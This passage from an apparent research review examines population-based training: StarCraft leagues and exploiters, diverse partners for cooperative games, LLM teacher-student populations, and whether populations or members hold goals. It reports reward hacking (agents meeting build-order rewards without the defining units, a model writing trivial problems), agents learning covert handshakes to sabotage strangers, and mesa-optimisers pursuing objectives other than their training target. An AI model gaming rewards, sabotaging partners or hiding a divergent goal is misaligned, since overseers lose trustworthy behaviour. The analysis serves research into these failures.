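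The exploiters had too little training time between resets. Matching the number of steps AlphaStar's exploiters had would have taken more than ten days per round, and the league would have gained very few new opponents. With shorter rounds, they could hardly catch up with the main agent, which was never reset, and the gap widened as training went on. They also started from a weaker imitation network than AlphaStar's. Rewarding them for beating the main agent was still right, but they were too weak to earn that reward, so the main agent learned little from playing them.

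Han and colleagues tried three new kinds of exploiter. A *specific exploiter* starts from one of six networks that the team had trained further on human games with a particular unit or strategy, such as an early attack with workers. It already plays in an unusual way and only has to learn to make that work against the main agent.

After each round, an *evolutionary exploiter* continues from the past exploiter of its kind with the best win rate against the main agent, instead of starting over. In trials with short rounds, several strong exploiters with nearly the same strategy entered the league in quick succession, and the main agent's predictions of its own success changed sharply. Each exploiter earned a high reward, but the later ones added little new. The team left this role out of its main run.

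The *adaptive evolutionary exploiter* continues from a past exploiter that no other exploiter has continued from and that beats the main agent in 20% to 50% of games. If several qualify, the program picks the one closest to 50%. If none does, for example because the only one available wins 70%, the program goes back to the imitation network. The training signal therefore differs from the selection criterion. The exploiter trains to win as often as possible, but the program selects a parent that still loses slightly more often than it wins. Such a parent has room to improve, and its descendants give the main agent opponents of about its own strength.

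The team ran each version of the league once, for a week, on the same hardware. Measured by relative population performance, the league with the new exploiters did only slightly better overall than the copy of AlphaStar's league, but its main agents did clearly better. Each new exploiter had half the computing power of those it replaced, and together the new exploiters used a much wider range of units. This suggests that variety among the exploiters helped the main agent more than their individual strength did, though the evidence is only one short run per version.

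Two further changes affected the main agent itself. Hand-written rules, such as preparing anti-air units after seeing enemy aircraft, helped a little, and a penalty for moving away from the version of itself from about 12 hours earlier helped much more. The early copy of AlphaStar had only a penalty for moving away from the imitation network, which held the main agent back when that network was weak.

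The main run lasted 57 days, with one main agent and eight exploiters, all of which used the adaptive rule. The main agent won all 24 games against two players at Master level and 11 of 12 against two grandmasters. The grandmaster who won a game said the agent was bad at multitasking. The agent played without AlphaStar's camera restriction. It also had all the improvements together, so these results cannot show how much the exploiters contributed.

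### Giving exploiters an assignment

In ROA-Star, Huang and colleagues kept AlphaStar's two types of exploiter, main and league, but gave most of the exploiters a specific strategy to try. The team selected 193 strategies from human games between Protoss players. Each summarized what one player built, including the first 20 items in order. AlphaStar's main agents had practised human strategies in a similar way, but its exploiters had not.

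While the main agent practised these strategies, the program recorded how often it won with each and how closely it followed the plan. These records determined what the exploiters did after a reset:

| Exploiter type | Share of resets | Starting weights | Strategy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 20% | as in AlphaStar | none |
| Exploitative | 30% | current main agent | one of those with which the main agent wins most |
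| Explorative | 50% | imitation network | one of those that the main agent follows least closely |

An exploitative exploiter starts with all the main agent's skills and spends its round refining one strong strategy, which can expose mistakes in how the main agent controls its units. An explorative exploiter looks for weaknesses in the main agent's overall strategy by trying plans that the main agent has hardly learned.

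The explorative exploiters needed a new reward because AlphaStar's was easy to hack. It measured how far an agent's build order was from the target, so an agent could earn much of the reward by building the common units and skipping the ones that defined the strategy. For example, one target plan includes a Dark Shrine, which a player needs to train invisible units called Dark Templars. An agent that skips the shrine and both Dark Templars can still match 17 of the 20 items, although the plan makes no sense without them.

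In ROA-Star, the exploiter earns credit for each correct item only until its first mistake, so an exploiter that leaves out the shrine now gets credit for at most ten items. An additional training term makes it more likely to build the item it missed. The team found that exploiters that got every earlier item of the Dark Templar plan right never built the last one under the old reward, but built it half the time under the new one.

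The team also trained all the agents to scout their opponents. A separate network, trained on human games, estimates what the opponent has built outside the agent's view. Every 30 seconds the agent receives a bonus if new information has made this estimate more accurate, so scouting is rewarded even before it helps win a game. Huang and colleagues trained one main agent with these additions and one without them for five days, then tested both against four fixed strategies. The additions raised the win rate against all four, from 22% to 52% against one and by 6 to 10 percentage points against the others.

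They then compared the whole system with their reconstruction of AlphaStar after ten days on the same hardware. Both main agents played every model from both leagues.

| | AlphaStar reconstruction | ROA-Star |
|---|---|---|
| Average win rate of the main agent | 70.2% | 84.1% |
| Lowest win rate against any one model | 1% | 44% |
| Relative population performance | 22% | 78% |

The average hides most of the difference.

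DeepMind took the declining win rates of AlphaStar's main exploiters as a sign that the main agents were becoming harder to exploit. In the reconstruction, the exploiters' win rates also fell, yet at the end an opponent beat the main agent in about 99% of games. An exploiter's falling reward is therefore poor evidence that the main agent is hard to exploit. ROA-Star's exploiters continued to play close games throughout the ten days.

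The reconstruction was far smaller than the original AlphaStar. At 11,000 steps per second, its main agent trained for about 9.5 billion steps in ten days, compared with 190 billion for each of DeepMind's main agents. The comparison between exploiters shows that those with assignments work better on a limited budget. With 20 times as much training, the ordinary exploiters might have found more of the same weaknesses.

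### Twenty games against the same agent

After 50 days of training, ROA-Star underwent a test that AlphaStar had not undergone. Three leading professionals each played 20 games against the same agent, in two sessions a week apart. They could watch replays during the breaks, and ROA-Star's team encouraged them to try different strategies. Two of them had chosen to be paid three times as much for a win as for a loss.

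ROA-Star won 12–8 against one player and drew 10–10 with each of the other two. Huang and colleagues conclude that the players had not found a strategy that could beat it continuously. But its overall win rate fell as the players became familiar with it. It won the opening best-of-five match against each player, so it won at least three of the first five games. Against the two players it drew with, it therefore won at most seven of the remaining 15.

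ROA-Star did well to stay so close to professional players, and nobody found a trick that won every game, but two of the professionals had the advantage after studying it. In a separate test, it won one best-of-three match against herO, then the second-ranked Protoss player in the world, and lost another.

### Practice partners for cooperative games

Designers build some populations to teach a member to cooperate with strangers. In the game *Overcooked*, two cooks make and serve onion soup in a shared kitchen. Two agents that train only with each other may settle on a fixed division of labour and fail with a partner who expects a different one. Designers therefore train a population of partners, freeze them, train one *cooperator* to work with all of them, and deliver only the cooperator.

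Fictitious Co-Play, which DJ Strouse and colleagues introduced in 2021, builds the population from independent self-play runs with different random starts. The designers save early, middle and final versions from each run, so the cooperator trains with both unskilled and skilled partners. A researcher at MIT Lincoln Laboratory, which was working on a related method, said that a DeepMind agent trained with diverse partners cooperated "remarkably" well with people in Overcooked.

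In this method, each partner is trained on the score it earns with its own copies, and nothing rewards it for differing from the partners in other runs. Teiletche, Ryu and colleagues (2026), in *PopGen*, measured the result in a simple game where two players have to meet at any of four equally good landmarks. They trained five populations of four self-play agents, and the populations covered 2.8 landmarks on average. Four agents choosing landmarks independently at random would cover 4 × (1 − 0.75⁴) ≈ 2.7 on average. In one population, all four agents went to the same landmark.

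In Overcooked, their self-play agents spent most of their actions on onions and almost never served a soup. The game rewarded each subtask, so a pair could earn points without finishing a soup. The cooperators that trained with these partners never learned to put onions in the pot, and they scored zero when a new partner would only fetch dishes and serve. This is a harsh test of Fictitious Co-Play, since better-trained partners would have served the soup. But it shows that the members of a population can all do well by their own reward while the population still lacks the partners that the cooperator needs.

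### How a partner can look different by sabotaging the game

A more direct way to get varied partners is to train them one at a time and reward each for being incompatible with those before it. The new member *m* maximises

score(*m*, *m*) − λ · score(*m*, *c*)

where *c* is the existing member with which *m* scores highest, and λ sets the size of the penalty. The first term rewards skill, because the member has to play well with a copy of itself. The second is supposed to reward a new convention, because two agents with different conventions usually do badly together.

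But they can also do badly together because one of them is trying to fail. Suppose two players choose between a left and a right door ten times and score a point whenever they choose the same one. After each round, both see what the other chose. One existing member always goes left and another always goes right. A third member could proceed as follows:

1. It goes left in the first round and right in the second.
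2. If its partner does the same, the partner must be a copy. Both then go left for the remaining eight rounds and score 10.
3. If its partner does anything else, the partner must be a stranger. From then on, it takes the door that the partner did not choose last time.

It matches only in the first round when paired with the member that always goes left, and it scores nothing when paired with the member that always goes right. The table compares it with two honest members, using λ = 0.25.

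| Third member | Score with a copy | Best score with an existing member | Objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always goes left | 10 | 10 | 7.50 |
| Alternates between left and right | 10 | 5 | 8.75 |
| Signals, then sabotages | 10 | 1 | 9.75 |

The saboteur gets the highest value, so training on this objective favours it over the member that alternates. Researchers call the opening signal a *handshake*. Reinforcement learning can find it by raising the objective, so nobody has to program it in.

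The population now appears more diverse because its members score badly with one another, but the cooperator gains almost nothing from the new partner. It can learn to signal by going left, then right, then left again, which earns the full score with the saboteur and loses a point with anyone who always goes left. A person is unlikely to use this signal or to ruin the game when it is missing.

### Making sabotage costly

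*Adversarial Diversity in Hanabi* (Cui, Lupu and colleagues, 2023) sets out three conditions for a reasonable partner. Its play should not depend on arbitrary labels, such as which colour is which. It should not sabotage the game, and its score with an unfamiliar partner should fall gradually instead of collapsing. The saboteur at the doors fails at least the second and third conditions.

Hanabi is a cooperative card game in which players cannot see their own cards and rely on hints from the others. Every move can carry information, so a secret signal is easy to hide. Cui and colleagues therefore built their method, ADVERSITY, on a form of training in which an agent interprets past moves as though a fixed, known policy had made them. The agent then cannot treat an odd opening as a handshake that identifies its partner as a copy of itself.

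*Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (Sarkar, Shih and Sadigh, 2023) introduces CoMeDi, which keeps the penalty for doing well with existing members and adds a third term called *mixed play*. In mixed play, a game starts with the new member and an existing one. At a random moment, a copy of the new member takes over the existing member's seat, and only points scored after the switch count.

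In the door game, suppose the switch comes after the fourth round. The alternating member continues its pattern, because both copies know which door comes next. The saboteur inferred from the opening moves that its partner was a stranger, so it keeps avoiding its partner's door even though the partner is now a copy, and scores nothing. If the switch is equally likely at every point from before the first round to after the last, the saboteur averages 1.7 points in mixed play, and both honest members average 5. Adding these points to the objective gives 13.75 for the alternating member, 12.5 for the member that always goes left and 11.5 for the saboteur.

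Under mixed play, a policy that could recognise the switch could still sabotage before it and cooperate afterwards, but the random timing makes this harder to learn. In a study with people playing Overcooked, a cooperator trained with CoMeDi did better than those trained with earlier methods and reached the level of expert human players.

A third remedy removes the conflicting objective from the partners. In *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient*, each agent maximises only its own reward in a modified version of the game. Extra agents called manipulators, used only during training, influence what it learns there to make the population diverse. An agent has no reason to sabotage the game, because doing so would lower its own reward. When the researchers paired agents from separate runs, this method outscored ordinary self-play and the older diversity objective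 in every Overcooked kitchen, and roughly matched or beat them in Hanabi.

In that test, a high score between members counts as a success, while the original objective rewards a low one. A low score can mean that two members have different conventions or that one is sabotaging the other, so it is a poor measure of useful diversity unless the designers also check how the members play.

### Partners with no reward at all

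PopGen avoids the problem by not training the partners. A language model writes many descriptions of possible players, such as a cook who only handles onions, and selects the most sensible ones. It turns each of these into a short program that plays the game. A second model checks whether recordings of the program's play fit the description. The first model revises the code until enough recordings pass or it runs out of attempts.

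Teiletche and colleagues also tested partners trained on a reward. They kept the descriptions, had the language model write a reward function for each one, and trained an agent on it. The judge accepted 43% of the recordings of these agents, compared with 66% for the programs. In a game about collecting food, the rates were 13% and 61%. An agent can often earn a reward for a behaviour without showing the behaviour. The judge had guided the revision of the programs, which may have raised their acceptance rate, but cooperators trained with the programs also scored higher with new partners in all four games.

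The researchers then compared PopGen with their own versions of the earlier methods. For each game, they paired each cooperator with four scripted partners it had not trained with. The table gives average rewards over five runs.

| Method | Meeting at a landmark | Collecting food | Hunting prey | Overcooked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 1.01 | 0.81 | 1.21 | 63 |
| Fictitious Co-Play | 0.93 | 0.80 | 1.27 | 41 |
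| CoMeDi | 1.56 | 0.59 | 1.02 | 86 |
| PopGen | 1.70 | 0.87 | 1.59 | 121 |

CoMeDi beat Fictitious Co-Play in the landmark game and Overcooked, but did worse in the other two games. Rewarding incompatible conventions therefore doesn't help in every game. CoMeDi also trains its cooperator differently, partly by imitating the partners, so the partners may not account for the whole difference in results.

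PopGen had the highest average in every game, but its lead in Overcooked came from a single partner. With a partner that filled and started the pot but never served, PopGen's cooperators scored 341 and CoMeDi's 81. With the other three partners, PopGen averaged about 47 and CoMeDi 88. Results also varied so much between runs that the two methods' scores overlap in both Overcooked and the landmark game.

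Teiletche and colleagues provide the clearest evidence for variety, in a test that changed only the number of different partners. Each cooperator trained in Overcooked with eight partners, some of which could be copies. When the partners had only one or two distinct behaviours, every cooperator scored close to zero with at least one new partner, but with three or more, the lowest score rose to as much as 39 on average. All the new partners were scripts, so the test did not show how well these cooperators would work with people.

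### Teachers and students made of language models

The same issue arises when one language model writes practice problems for another, because a difficult problem is not always useful. In *PopuLoRA*, Creus Castanyer, Bradway and colleagues (2026) trained four teachers and four students, each a small set of extra weights on the same frozen 7-billion-parameter model. Teachers wrote Python problems in which students had to work out a program's input, its output or the program itself. A computer ran the code to check the answers.

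A student received 1 for a correct answer, −0.5 for a wrong one and −1 for an answer in the wrong format. A teacher received −1 for a faulty problem and 0 for one that its student never solved. Otherwise, its reward was the share of the student's attempts that failed. With eight attempts per problem, a teacher received 0.875 for a problem solved once and 0 for one solved every time.

If each attempt succeeds with probability *q*, the teacher's expected reward for a valid problem is

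(1 − *q*) − (1 − *q*)⁸

The first term is the expected share of failures, and the second removes the reward for cases in which all eight attempts fail.

| Student's chance per attempt | 90% | 50% | 26% | 5% | 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher's expected reward | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.65 | 0.29 | 0.07 |

The reward is highest for problems that the student solves about a quarter of the time, so teachers have little incentive to write trivial or nearly impossible ones. A student also learns most directly from problems that it solves on some attempts and fails on others, so the two rewards are fairly compatible.

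PopuLoRA paired teachers and students of similar strength. Every ten steps, it replaced the lowest-rated teacher and the lowest-rated student with modified or combined versions of stronger ones. A teacher's rating rose when its student did worse than expected. Population-Based Post-Training copies models according to a validation score, but a PopuLoRA teacher's reward and rating did not measure whether its students became better at anything else.

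For comparison, Creus Castanyer and colleagues trained one model to both write and solve problems. Its solve rate rose to almost 100%, while its problems became simpler. By step 100, one problem was a function that multiplied a number by three. The model was earning its reward as a solver, but it was writing almost no problems it could learn from.

In the population, the students' solve rate rose and fell as the advantage shifted between teachers and students. The teachers' programs became longer, more deeply nested and more varied in structure, so the teachers did not drift towards trivial problems. But these measurements describe the form of the code, and a program can become longer and more nested without a student learning anything new from it.

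The researchers also tested the models on ten coding and mathematics benchmarks they had not trained on. The table gives the averages and the results on LiveCodeBench, a collection of recent programming-contest problems.

| Model | LiveCodeBench | All ten benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 14.3% | 38.8% |
| One model in both roles | 16.5% | 42.3% |
| One pair: teacher | 16.6% | 44.9% |
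| One pair: student | 17.3% | 45.4% |
| Four pairs: teachers | 27.1% | 44.9% |
| Four pairs: students | 27.4% | 45.5% |

Separating the two roles raised the overall average by about three points, but going from one pair to four added almost nothing. The four-pair population did much better on LiveCodeBench but worse on several mathematics tests. A run with eight pairs averaged about 42.5%, though it had trained for only half as long.

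The paper's main text reports that the population beat the single model on every benchmark it lists, but the detailed results do not fully support this. On AIME 24, a mathematics competition, the main text gives 11.7% for the population and 6.7% for the single model, while the detailed table gives 5.8% for both teachers and students and 8.3% for the single model. The table also shows the single model slightly ahead on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems.

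The teachers' own scores make it harder to judge whether their problems were useful. Teachers were never rewarded for solving anything, yet with four pairs they gained 6.1 points over the original model, almost as much as the students' 6.7. Writing valid programs may be good practice in itself, so the students' gains cannot simply be credited to the problems they solved. Researchers could measure the value of those problems by training new students on problems saved from early and late in the run, then comparing the students on the same benchmarks.

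## Who has the goal? The arguments and how to test them

PopuLoRA was designed to produce better students, but each teacher's reward depended only on how often its own student failed. Evolution also raises the question of who has the goal, because it acts on individuals but produces herds and colonies with properties of their own. Biologists, philosophers and AI researchers have given roughly four answers. The first is that only the members have goals. The second is that the population is itself an optimiser. The third is that the target belongs to the designers' selection rule, while a trained member may acquire a different one. The fourth is that a goal is whatever best predicts behaviour.

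### Fleet deer and fleet herds

The biologist George Williams argued for the members in 1966 by contrasting a fleet herd of deer with a herd of fleet deer. If predators catch the slowest deer, each generation runs a little faster, and so does the herd. This herd of fleet deer is fast only because selection made individual deer faster. A fleet herd would need a feature that evolved because it helps the herd, such as a division of labour between lookouts and followers.

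By this standard, most PBT populations are herds of fleet deer. PBT copies a member for its own score, so we can explain why the average rises without assuming that the population has a goal. Mahajan's five Sudoku policies are closer to a fleet herd. Credit for a correct answer depended on how many other policies had also found it, so they specialised because specialising helped the group.

In *Goal Attributions in Biology*, Okasha (2022) says that an evolved organism can be treated as an agent only if it has unity of purpose, meaning that its traits evolved because they contribute to a single overall goal. Most organisms meet this condition, but some don't. Some male fruit flies of the species *Drosophila pseudoobscura* carry an X chromosome whose genes kill the sperm that carry a Y. This harms the fly, which produces far fewer viable sperm, but benefits the X chromosome. An ant infected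 with a liver fluke climbs a blade of grass every evening and clamps itself to the tip, where a sheep may eat it. The fluke needs a sheep to complete its life cycle. The goals of the fly and the ant don't explain what happens in these cases.

Organisms usually pass this test because they have evolved ways to suppress conflict among their genes. Groups often lack such mechanisms. According to Robert Wilson's review of Okasha's 2018 book *Agents and Goals in Evolution*, Okasha accepts groups as agents only when they resemble superorganisms, because members' selfish interests can undermine the group's unity.

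The AlphaStar league fails this condition badly, because a main exploiter gains reward exactly when a main agent loses it. Evolution strategies meet it, but only because the perturbed copies have no training signals that could conflict.

Wilson objects that unity comes in degrees. People ordinarily have a lot of inner conflict, and we still say that they have goals. He also doubts that disunity in an organism forces us to attribute goals to its parts instead. If a plant's mitochondria make it male-sterile, Okasha would attribute the goal of sterility to the mitochondrial genes, but one could equally say that the plant has some parts that work badly.

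Conflict inside a group can serve the group. A company that pays a team to break into its own computers has employees with opposite tasks but is still one company. *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems* (2026) treats the corporation as an agent over and above its members and draws on the philosopher Christian List's definition of an intentional agent. Such an agent has states that represent how things are, states that represent how it would like things to be, and the capacity to act on both.

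The league's table of win rates is a state of the first kind. A state of the second kind is harder to find. The matchmaking formula pushes training towards main agents that are hard to exploit, but nothing in the league represents that outcome. PBT has a clearer candidate, because its fitness function is written out in the code. But List's main reason for treating collectives as agents is that social scientists could not otherwise make sense of their behaviour. That reason is weaker for PBT, because anyone with access to the program can read its selection rule.

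### A search that ends with an output

In *Selection vs Control* (2019), the AI researcher Abram Demski divides optimisation into two kinds. A selection process tries options, gets feedback on each and then outputs one. A control process, such as the guidance system of a heat-seeking missile, takes a single path and cannot go back, so every decision matters. Demski gives natural selection as an example of powerful selection, and nothing in his description requires a selection process to have a mind.

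PBT fits the description of a selection process quite well, because it tries many combinations of weights and settings, scores them and returns the best. In Jaderberg's toy problem, two members that could each learn only half of the task reached the maximum of a score that neither trained on. If an optimiser is something that reliably finds high-scoring options, the pair was an optimiser for that score, but neither member was.

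In Demski's central examples, trying one option does not change how good the others will be later. PBT differs in this respect, because copying a member now determines which weights will be available later. This is how PBT came to cut the learning rate too early on ImageNet. Leagues differ even more, because a member's results depend on which opponents the league has already produced. Demski sets aside searches whose objective depends on their own earlier choices as a strange case of little interest, but league training normally works this way.

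Another view is that the optimiser is the training program, which compares the members and selects which to copy. On this view, the members are only the options, and "the population optimises fitness" is a loose way of saying that the program does.

Okasha has a related worry about describing natural selection itself as an agent, rather than its products, such as organisms. According to Wilson, Okasha thinks this often leads to confusion, and he finds no theoretical justification for the general claim that natural selection maximises fitness. Similarly, Borghi and colleagues' convergence theorem for PBT holds only under strict conditions, so researchers need to check whether a particular run maximises its fitness.

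Demski ends his essay unsure whether selection and control are two kinds of thing or two ways of analysing the same thing. A chess program searches through moves, but it also plays one real game in which every move matters. Similarly, an AlphaStar main agent is the product of a long training process, but during a game on Battle.net it is a controller with one chance to win. The objective it pursues in that game need not be the objective of the process that produced it.

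### Selected for one thing, pursuing another

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes a system's purpose from its goal. A bottle cap's purpose is to keep water in the bottle, because people designed it to do that, but the cap doesn't search for ways to do it. A system has a goal in the paper's sense only if it searches internally through possible outputs or plans for those that score well on an objective it represents.

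Training might produce a network that does this, which Hubinger and colleagues call a *mesa-optimiser*. They call its objective the *mesa-objective*, and the criterion that training used to choose between possible networks the *base objective*. Their example is an agent that earns a reward for reaching doors in a maze. If every door in training is red, an agent that heads for doors and an agent that heads for red things earn the same reward. The two agents behave differently only in a maze with blue doors and other objects that are red.

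In PBT, both the training signal and the fitness meet the definition of a base objective. A member of the Capture the Flag population could therefore end up pursuing wins, the events in its reward table, or something else that correlated with both during training.

Alex Turner argues in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) that selecting agents for X does not in general produce agents that pursue X. If a robot receives a reward if and only if it puts trash in a bin, selecting for reward selects equally strongly for putting trash in bins, so a robot that cares about the reward itself has no advantage. Turner's main evidence is that evolution selected for genetic fitness without producing animals that pursue it. Hubinger's team use the same comparison, citing people who decide not to have children, but warn that the analogy would not survive intense scrutiny.

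The argument applies to copying at least as well as to rewards. An exploit step copies a whole network based on a few scores, without information about what inside the network produced them. A Capture the Flag member that won because it valued flags in the right proportions would spread just as fast as one that won because it valued winning.

Okasha discusses a biological case in which an experiment can separate the goal of a behaviour from the reason it evolved. Freshwater plankton move up and down in the water each day. The philosopher Larry Wright pointed out in 1973 that researchers can use artificial light to show that the plankton are keeping the light around them constant. But the behaviour probably evolved because of something that varies with light, such as the risk from predators. In PBT, the training signal corresponds to the light and fitness corresponds to the risk from predators,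 and researchers can change either one without the other.

Hubinger and colleagues define an optimiser by its internal structure, so the strict version of this position needs evidence that a member searches internally. Replays and win rates cannot show this. Demski thinks the definition leaves out too much. A plant, for example, achieves complicated goals in a complicated environment with no apparent explicit target. A game-playing network could likewise be very effective at the wrong thing without searching through plans.

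Turner also limits his claim to policy-gradient methods that do not use a model of the environment, and he writes that he had not analysed language models trained with reinforcement learning after pretraining. The members in Population-Based Post-Training and PopuLoRA are models of that kind. They probably learned about reward during pretraining, so reinforcement learning could strengthen reasoning about reward from the start.

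Selection may also limit how far a member can stray from the population's objective. *Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning* describes systems with a slow outer loss, such as bankruptcy or death, and a fast inner loss that may be misguided. A firm can pursue the wrong internal target for a few years, but if the target loses enough money, the firm disappears. In PBT, copying a better member over a worse one serves the same function as bankruptcy. This protection applies only while copying continues and only in the situations where the program measures fitness.

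### Goals as predictions

On Daniel Dennett's *intentional stance*, a system has a goal if treating it as pursuing that goal is a useful way to understand its behaviour. This test doesn't require looking inside the system, and it allows different goals at different levels. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) gives the example of a termite colony. The goal of building a mound may predict the colony's behaviour very well, although it would be unreasonable to ascribe that goal to a single termite.

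Too many things could pass this test. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe behaves as though it aimed to block it. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) therefore defines an agent more strictly, as a system that would change its policy if its actions influenced the world differently. The rock doesn't qualify, because it would not grow if the pipe were wider.

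They illustrate this with a mouse in the middle of three squares. The cheese is in the right square with probability 0.9 and otherwise in the left. The ice is slippery, so the mouse reaches the side it chose with probability 0.75 and slides to the other side with probability 0.25. If it chooses right, its chance of finding the cheese is

0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70

and if it chooses left, the chance is 0.30. Now suppose the ice gets worse, and the mouse slides the wrong way with probability 0.75. Choosing right then gives

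0.25 × 0.9 + 0.75 × 0.1 = 0.30

so a mouse that knows about the ice will choose left. The cheese has not moved, but the mouse's actions have different effects, and it acts differently because of this.

A thermostat fails the test because it would still switch the heater on in a cold room if someone rewired the heater to cool the room. But designers who knew about the rewiring would have built a different thermostat, so the thermostat together with its designers passes. For the same reason, Kenton and colleagues count the reinforcement learning process as an agent, but generally not the frozen policy it produces.

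This test gives a different result for each method. In ES, the loop that scores copies and moves the centre adapts, but no single copy does, so only the whole process could be an agent. In PBT, both a single member's training and the whole run would produce a different policy if the rules of the game changed, so there are agents at both levels. In the league, the learners and their training pass the test, but the frozen players fail.

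Kenton and colleagues also test whether something is a goal or only a means to one by cutting the connection between the two and checking whether the system still responds to changes in the supposed means. Suppose captured flags no longer affected who wins Capture the Flag. A member with a fixed reward table would still train to capture flags. Over many rounds, however, PBT would probably lower the value of flags in the tables, because members that ignored flags would win more often. Flags would then be a goal for the member's own training but only a means to winning for the run as a whole, so the first and second positions would both be partly right.

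The drawback is that the number of agents depends on which variables the analyst includes. One of their examples is an actor-critic system, a common reinforcement learning design in which a critic learns to predict the reward and an actor chooses the action the critic rates highest. With all the variables in the model, the method finds two agents. The actor aims for a high rating from the critic and the critic aims for accurate predictions, so neither aims at the reward itself. If the model leaves out the critic's details, the method finds one agent, which acts to influence the reward. Kenton and colleagues consider both descriptions accurate.

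Shared rewards cause a more serious problem. When a person and a robot have exactly the same objective, the method merges them into one agent. Kenton's team regard this as a mistake that future work should correct. The method would presumably also merge the members of a population if they all received the collective score as their payoff. *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (2026) examines when several agents form a single one. It criticises earlier work for measuring emergent behaviour without a criterion for when a collective agent exists, or for offering a criterion that applies only in a particular field.

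### One round of copying and learning

When selection and members' own training push in different directions, the population's average does not show how strong each push was. Biologists separate them with an equation that George Price published in 1970:

*w̄* · Δ*z̄* = Cov(*w*, *z*) + E(*w* · Δ*z*)

*z* is a member's trait, *w* is the number of copies it leaves, and Δ*z* is the change in the trait between the member and its copies. A bar means an average over the population. The covariance on the right is the effect of selection, which is positive if members with higher *z* leave more copies. The last term is the average of Δ*z*, weighted by how many copies each member leaves. *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning* (2025) connects the equation to learning algorithms more generally.

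Suppose the four members of a Capture the Flag population spend 20%, 40%, 60% and 80% of their time defending. Selection favours defence because it wins games, but the members' private rewards favour attack. In the copying step, the member that defends least copies the one that defends most. Every member then trains on its private reward, which reduces the time it spends defending by 20 percentage points.

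| Trait before copying | Copies | Trait of each copy after training |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0 | none left |
| 0.4 | 1 | 0.2 |
| 0.6 | 1 | 0.4 |
| 0.8 | 2 | 0.6 |

The average number of copies is 1, so *w̄* drops out. The covariance is the average of *w* · *z* minus the product of the two averages:

(0 × 0.2 + 1 × 0.4 + 1 × 0.6 + 2 × 0.8)/4 − 1 × 0.5 = 0.65 − 0.50 = 0.15

Copying raises the average from 0.50 to 0.65, and the training term of −0.2 then lowers it to 0.45. The net fall of 0.05 could also come from a population with no selection and a slight tendency to attack, so the start and end averages alone can't distinguish the two cases.

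Repeating the round with the same copying rule shows which of the two forces prevails.

| Round | Average at the start | After copying | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.65 | 0.45 |
| 2 | 0.45 | 0.55 | 0.35 |
| 3 | 0.35 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| 4 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.00 |

Selection adds 0.15 in the first round, 0.10 in the second, 0.05 in the third and nothing after that, because copying removes the differences between members and has no effect once all four are alike. Training still subtracts 0.2 every round, so the members' private rewards determine where they end up.

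PBT avoids this outcome if its mutations change the training itself. For example, a member with a mutated reward table might lose 0.1 per round instead of 0.2. It would then defend more than the others, they would copy its table, and the training term would shrink for the whole population. In the long run, selection has its largest effect by changing what the members learn, so it matters a lot whether a member inherits its reward along with its weights.

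The other two methods are extreme cases. The noise in ES averages to zero, so the expected update is proportional to the covariance between the copies' scores and their noise. The copies do not learn, so the second term is zero. In AlphaStar's league, the learners never copied one another, so the first term is zero for the main agents and all their improvement came from learning. The league influenced them through the opponents it supplied.

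### Four interventions

These differences suggest four experiments. Researchers could change only the selection criterion, change only the rewards, stop selection, or remove one member. Okasha cautions that no experiment can detect the difference, if there is one, between really having a goal and behaving in every respect as though one had it. But experiments can show which signal controls behaviour, and whether that changes when training ends.

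| Intervention | ES | PBT | League |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change the criterion, keep the rewards | impossible, because one score does both jobs | inherited settings shift towards the new criterion, and behaviour follows | new opponent weights produce different main agents |
| Change the rewards, keep the criterion | impossible for the same reason | the population recovers if mutation can offset the change | members follow the new rewards |
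| Stop selection | the centre stops moving | members drift towards their own training signal | main agents adapt to a fixed set of opponents |
| Remove one member | the step becomes slightly noisier | little effect late in training | large effect if no other member plays its strategy |

The league has no direct equivalent of a selection criterion, so the table uses the rule that picks opponents.

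Dalibard and Jaderberg's FIRE PBT came close to the first experiment. It kept the same loss but let some networks survive because they were improving fast. The population found different and better learning-rate schedules, but the method also added groups and evaluators, so the survival criterion wasn't the only change. Wang's apple games are less informative on this point because no run changed only whose points counted towards fitness.

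In their league experiment, Vinyals and colleagues changed only how opponents were chosen, and favoring hard opponents produced stronger agents. Someone who believes that only members have goals can accept this result, because opponents are part of a member's environment and any learner adapts to its environment. The PBT result is harder to explain that way, because a member that trained with a high learning rate for longer did so as a result of a comparison with other members, which its own loss never included.

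A cleaner version would start two PBT populations from identical members with identical reward tables, then select one population for wins and the other for, say, captured flags. If selection only decides which members remain, the populations should stop diverging once each descends from a single founder. If selection steers learning, the inherited reward tables should keep diverging after that.

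Changing the rewards would test whether a population can correct for a bad training signal. Okasha describes two marks of goal-directedness that the philosopher Ernest Nagel proposed. A goal-directed system can reach the same end from different starting points, and it compensates for disturbances. Xu's puzzle experiment fits both, though it disturbed the settings and not the rewards. The independent runs lost almost 35 points on average from the poor start, but PBPT lost only about one. Nagel saw that the two marks are not enough, because a marble dropped anywhere in a bowl also ends up at the bottom. He added a third requirement, which Okasha finds somewhat obscure, to exclude such cases.

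In Capture the Flag, the first reward tables were random, but the population still learned to win. That is a mild form of the experiment, and a severe form would reverse the sign of a reward, for example by rewarding members when the other team captures a flag. The mutations that Jaderberg's team allowed could shrink the harmful reward but not reverse it. How far a population can correct its members' rewards therefore depends on what the designers allow to mutate.

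The leagues show little sign of correcting themselves. Han's team had to design new exploiters when the first ones proved too weak, and Huang's team had to rewrite a reward that was easy to hack. In both cases the designers noticed and closed the gap between the rewards and their target. This supports the view that a league's target belongs to its designers.

Borghi's team have run a small version of the third experiment, since there is no selection between copying rounds. Fitness fell then, but the team had designed the loss to conflict with fitness, so the result shows that members can drift but not how often they do in practice.

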